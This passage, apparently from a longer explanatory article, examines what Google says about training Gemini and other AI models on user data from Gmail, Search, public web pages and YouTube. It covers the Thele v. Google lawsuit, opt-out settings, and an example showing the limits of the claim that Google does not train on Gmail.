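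Google says in its consumer notice that it needs real chats to make its models safer and more accurate, which also benefits users. Anyone who objects can opt out. King and colleagues want the law to require companies to ask users before training on their chats. This would protect people who never open the settings, but it would probably leave developers with far fewer chats to learn from. The study does not estimate how much worse their models would be.

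## What Google says about Gmail, Search, YouTube and other user data

The rules described so far apply to what people type, say or upload to Gemini. Google also holds their emails, documents, photos, searches and videos, most of which it collected for other purposes. It denies training Gemini on Gmail inboxes. It openly trains on Search history unless the user opts out, and it trains on some YouTube videos without letting their creators opt out.

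### Scanning, fetching and training

People arguing about Gmail often confuse three things that Google can do with an email. Gmail scans incoming mail for features such as filtering spam, sorting promotions into their own tab and offering to add a flight to the calendar. Gemini searches the inbox when a user asks a question that an email can answer. If the user asks when their plane leaves, for example, Gemini finds the airline's confirmation and uses it to write a reply. Training on the inbox would mean using stored emails as examples to change the model itself.

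Google has also trained models for some of Gmail's own features. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen et al., 2019) describes one used only to suggest how to finish a sentence. The Google researchers trained it on emails that users had written and took precautions against it reproducing private text. So a promise not to train Gemini on email doesn't rule out training other models on it.

### Three denials about Gmail

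Google first denied training on Gmail in March 2023, shortly after it opened Bard to the public. The AI researcher Kate Crawford asked Bard where its training data came from and posted the answer, which listed Gmail among the sources. Google replied that Bard was an early experiment that would make mistakes, and that it had not trained Bard on Gmail data. The denial was unqualified but covered only Bard. Bard's answer was poor evidence, because a language model doesn't have access to a list of its training data.

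The claim came back in November 2025, when the security company Malwarebytes and others wrote that Google was using people's emails and attachments to train AI unless they turned off Gmail's "smart features". Google called the reports misleading. It told reporters that it had not changed anyone's settings and did not use Gmail content to train Gemini. Malwarebytes corrected its article and said that new wording and placement of the settings had contributed to the misunderstanding. *Script of my national radio report yesterday* (Weinstein, 2025) called the story a rumor and linked it to wider confusion about when large technology companies use AI.

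Google made its most detailed promise on 7 April 2026, in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private*. The company said it "does not train its foundational AI models, including Gemini, on your personal emails", and that Gemini in Gmail reads only what it needs for a task, such as summarising a long email, and does not keep the data afterwards. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* makes a similar promise for the assistant built into those apps and extends it to "other generative AI models".

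One of these promises covers only "foundational" models, not smaller ones such as spam filters. The other, not to keep data, applies to Gemini in Gmail, the assistant inside the mailbox, but not to the separate Gemini app, which has its own rules. No public document or test appears to contradict Google's denials, but outsiders cannot inspect the company's training data to confirm them.

### *Thele v. Google*

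Two users have sued Google over Gemini's access to their messages. According to The National Law Review, the complaint in *Thele v. Google* alleges that smart features had been on by default since 10 October 2025, although the setting's description still began "When you turn this setting on, you agree". Thomas Thele says he never turned it on and Google did not notify him. These claims seem to conflict with Google's statement that it had not changed anyone's settings, and the court has not decided which is right.

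Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in a US federal court requires a concrete harm or a real threat of one. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quoted the judge as saying that they "have not alleged that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking". They had described what Gemini could read in their accounts without identifying anything it had read, and they had not noticed any sign of it, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions. Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies against class actions, noted that the judge also refused to consider an order against future conduct, partly because the plaintiffs could switch the feature off.

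Google therefore won at this stage without having to show what Gemini does with email. Doing what the ruling requires is also difficult for users, because they can rarely see which of their messages a feature has processed.

The judge let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had done so, accusing Google of secretly letting Gemini scan emails, messages and video chats. The court appears to have issued no public ruling on the amended complaint by early December 2026. Even if the plaintiffs won on unlawful scanning, that would not show that Google had trained a model on their mail.

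### How part of an email can end up in training data

In early 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a person's other Google services to tailor its answers. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says the feature is off by default and that users choose which apps to connect. Google lists the choices as Workspace (which includes Gmail and Drive), Photos, Search services and YouTube.

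Thurrott's *Google Gemini Can Now Be Personalized Using Data From Google Apps* quoted Google as saying at the launch that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". Google said it trained on "limited info" instead.

Google describes the training that "directly" leaves out on a help page for the same feature in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search. By April 2026, the page said that Google trains generative models on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" drawn from people's emails, files and photos to answer their prompts. If an email is brief or especially relevant, Google added, "the summary may just be the email or file". PC Gamer quoted a similarly worded passage from the Gemini app's help pages.

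What Gemini infers from a user's data can reveal as much as an excerpt from it. If someone asks for holiday ideas, the model might infer from their receipts that they have a small child. Thurrott reported that Gemini could also find a van's licence plate number in a user's photos. Even if Google never trains on the photo, it may train on a conversation in which Gemini gives the number.

Google says it takes steps to "reduce" personal information before this kind of training, except when dealing with abuse or harm. It does not promise to remove all of it. Human reviewers also see some of the summaries and excerpts, including short emails used in full. Google asks people not to connect apps that contain personal or confidential information they don't want used for training. Nearly every inbox contains such information, so most people who followed this advice could not use the feature with Gmail.

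An email reaches the training data this way only if the user has connected Gmail, the model has used that email to answer, and the user's settings allow training. The separate training choice that McNeal reported in November should let people refuse training while keeping Gmail connected to Gemini, which Keep Activity did not allow. The new checkbox for text and uploads presumably covers a reply that quotes an email, but it is less clear whether the checkbox covers text that Gemini fetched without quoting.

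Refusing in Gemini does not change the settings for Search, so someone who has connected Gmail to both has to refuse in each. Disconnecting Gmail or deleting the original email does not delete what either service has already saved.

### Search history and the images in it

In June 2026 Google started moving Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News to a setting called Search Services History. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* lists "training generative AI models" among the uses of the saved data. The history includes what people search for, the results they view, the places they look at in Maps, the travel they book and the answers they get from AI Mode. It can also include data from connected apps such as Gmail.

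The setting also covers images, files, audio and video that people share with these services. If someone photographs a rash and asks Google Lens what it is, Google may save the picture and use it for training. A "Save media" box controls this material separately from the rest of the history.

Google carried over each person's on or off choice for Web & App Activity to the new history setting, according to its *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Search Engine Roundtable published an email in which Google told users that the media box would follow the same rule. People who had agreed to let Google save their searches could therefore also be sharing their pictures for AI training, unless they read the email and unticked the box.

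*Is Google using your searches to train its AI?* (Min, 2026) described the change as an expansion of the data Google collects and reported that it explicitly excludes Google Photos. The exclusion covers the photo library itself, but if a user connects Photos to Search, Google may still train its AI on the summaries and inferences that Search draws from their pictures.

Google says it disconnects the data from people's accounts before training and filters out many identifying details. It then keeps the training data for up to four years. It promises to ask permission before outside reviewers see someone's media to help improve its models, but makes no such promise about training a model on that media.

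Google says it does not train generative models on the Search history of people with school or university accounts. It makes no such promise on these pages to people with employer accounts, so the Workspace commitment should not be taken to cover what an employee types into Google Search.

When Google introduced the setting, the main way to opt out of training was to turn off the whole history. This stops Google from training on future activity unless the user sends feedback, but Google can still use past history that the user has not deleted. BGR's *Google Is Using Your Search Data To Train AI* noted in late June that some users did not yet have the new menu and still had to use the older controls.

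On 30 November 2026 Google announced that it would also separate saving history from AI training for its Search services. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) says that people will be able to refuse training and keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history. TechRadar's *Google is finally letting you keep your Search History* confirmed that training will stay on unless people opt out. McNeal's *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* (2026) says that the choice will apply to future activity and reach users worldwide over the coming months. People who also want to withdraw older searches would be safest deleting them.

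### Public web pages and shared documents

Google can train its AI models on what people publish openly, regardless of their account settings. Its privacy policy used to say that it used "publicly available information" to help train its "language models", and named Google Translate as an example. On 1 July 2023, Google changed "language models" to "AI models" and added Bard and the AI services it sells to businesses, called Cloud AI. Gizmodo reported this as Google reserving the right to use anything people post online. Google replied that its policy had long covered training on the open web, and that the update only clarified that newer services were included.

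As Google said, the practice was older than the new wording. But the new wording described a wider range of uses, because "AI models" covers image and video generators as well as language models. In its October 2026 notice for Gemini, Google still listed "publicly accessible sources" among the information it uses to develop machine-learning technologies.

In April 2024, The New York Times reported that one motive for the change was to let Google use public Google Docs, restaurant reviews on Google Maps and other online material for more of its AI products. The newspaper cited members of Google's privacy team and an internal message. Google replied that it had not begun training on new types of data because of the change. It said it did not use Docs to train language models without users' explicit permission, and pointed to a voluntary programme for testing experimental features.

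The report is good evidence of what some people inside Google wanted the policy to allow, but it does not show that Google trained on public Docs. It also concerned documents open to the public, and most users' files are not public. When anyone with the link can open a file, a web crawler will normally find it only if someone posts the link on a public page.

Google still has a programme of the kind it mentioned. Under the terms for personal accounts in Workspace Experiments, which Google (2026) last updated on 10 March, people who join get early access to AI features in Gmail and Docs. In return, Google collects their prompts and the Workspace content they include or refer to. Google's help page on Gemini in Gmail and Docs refers members of the programme to these separate terms, so the usual promise about training may not cover them.

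Since 2023, website owners have been able to keep their pages out of Gemini's training with a control called Google-Extended. In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of another control, which removes a site from AI-written answers in Search. This second control affects which pages Google shows and draws on in those answers, so using it alone does not opt a site out of training. Someone who posted on a public forum years ago can't use either control and depends on whoever runs the forum.

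Writers and artists have also sued Google under copyright law for training on their work. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that a judge dismissed the claims about ten models, not including Gemini, but let some other infringement claims continue. A privacy complaint about a public post would raise different questions.

### YouTube videos and viewing history

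Google has confirmed that it trains AI models on material that users upload to YouTube. It told the New York Times in 2024 that it trained models on some YouTube content, as its agreements with creators allowed. In June 2025, CNBC reported that Google had confirmed using YouTube videos to train Gemini and the video generator Veo 3. Google said that it used only some of YouTube's videos and honoured its agreements with creators and media companies, but it did not say which videos it used.

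Creators cannot opt out of Google's own training on their YouTube videos. They can decide whether other companies may train on them, and that setting is off by default. For its own training, Google relies instead on YouTube's terms of service. Creators did accept those terms, but many did so years before AI could generate video from text, and leaving YouTube would mean losing their audience.

Google's confirmation concerned uploaded videos, not viewing history, and YouTube viewing history is not part of Search Services History. But Google's October notice lists YouTube history among the information Gemini may collect when someone uses Gemini with YouTube. What a person watches can therefore become part of a Gemini chat, as an email can.

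### Testing the sentence "Google does not train on your Gmail"

Suppose a clinic emails a patient to confirm an appointment with a fertility specialist at three o'clock on Tuesday. Gmail scans the message and offers to add the appointment to her calendar. The next day she asks the Gemini app, which she has connected to Gmail, when her appointment is. Gemini finds the email and tells her.

The sentence is only about training, so neither the scanning nor the fetching contradicts it. If Google's statements are true, Google is not feeding whole inboxes into Gemini's training, which is what people most feared in November 2025. The patient still cannot tell from the sentence whether Google uses her mail to improve a spam filter.

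If her settings allow training, however, Google may train a model on her chat with Gemini. The clinic's email is so short that Gemini's summary could contain the entire message, including the specialist, the day and the time, and these details could be used in training unless Google's filters catch them. Google could still say accurately that it had not trained directly on her inbox, but she would have good reason to feel misled. The clinic wrote the email but has no setting that lets it refuse.

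If she had asked the same question in Gmail's assistant and had not joined Workspace Experiments, Google's promise not to train on her content would have applied. An accurate version of the sentence would be that Google says it does not train Gemini on people's inboxes but, unless they refuse, may train on the parts of their emails that the Gemini app or Search uses to answer their questions.
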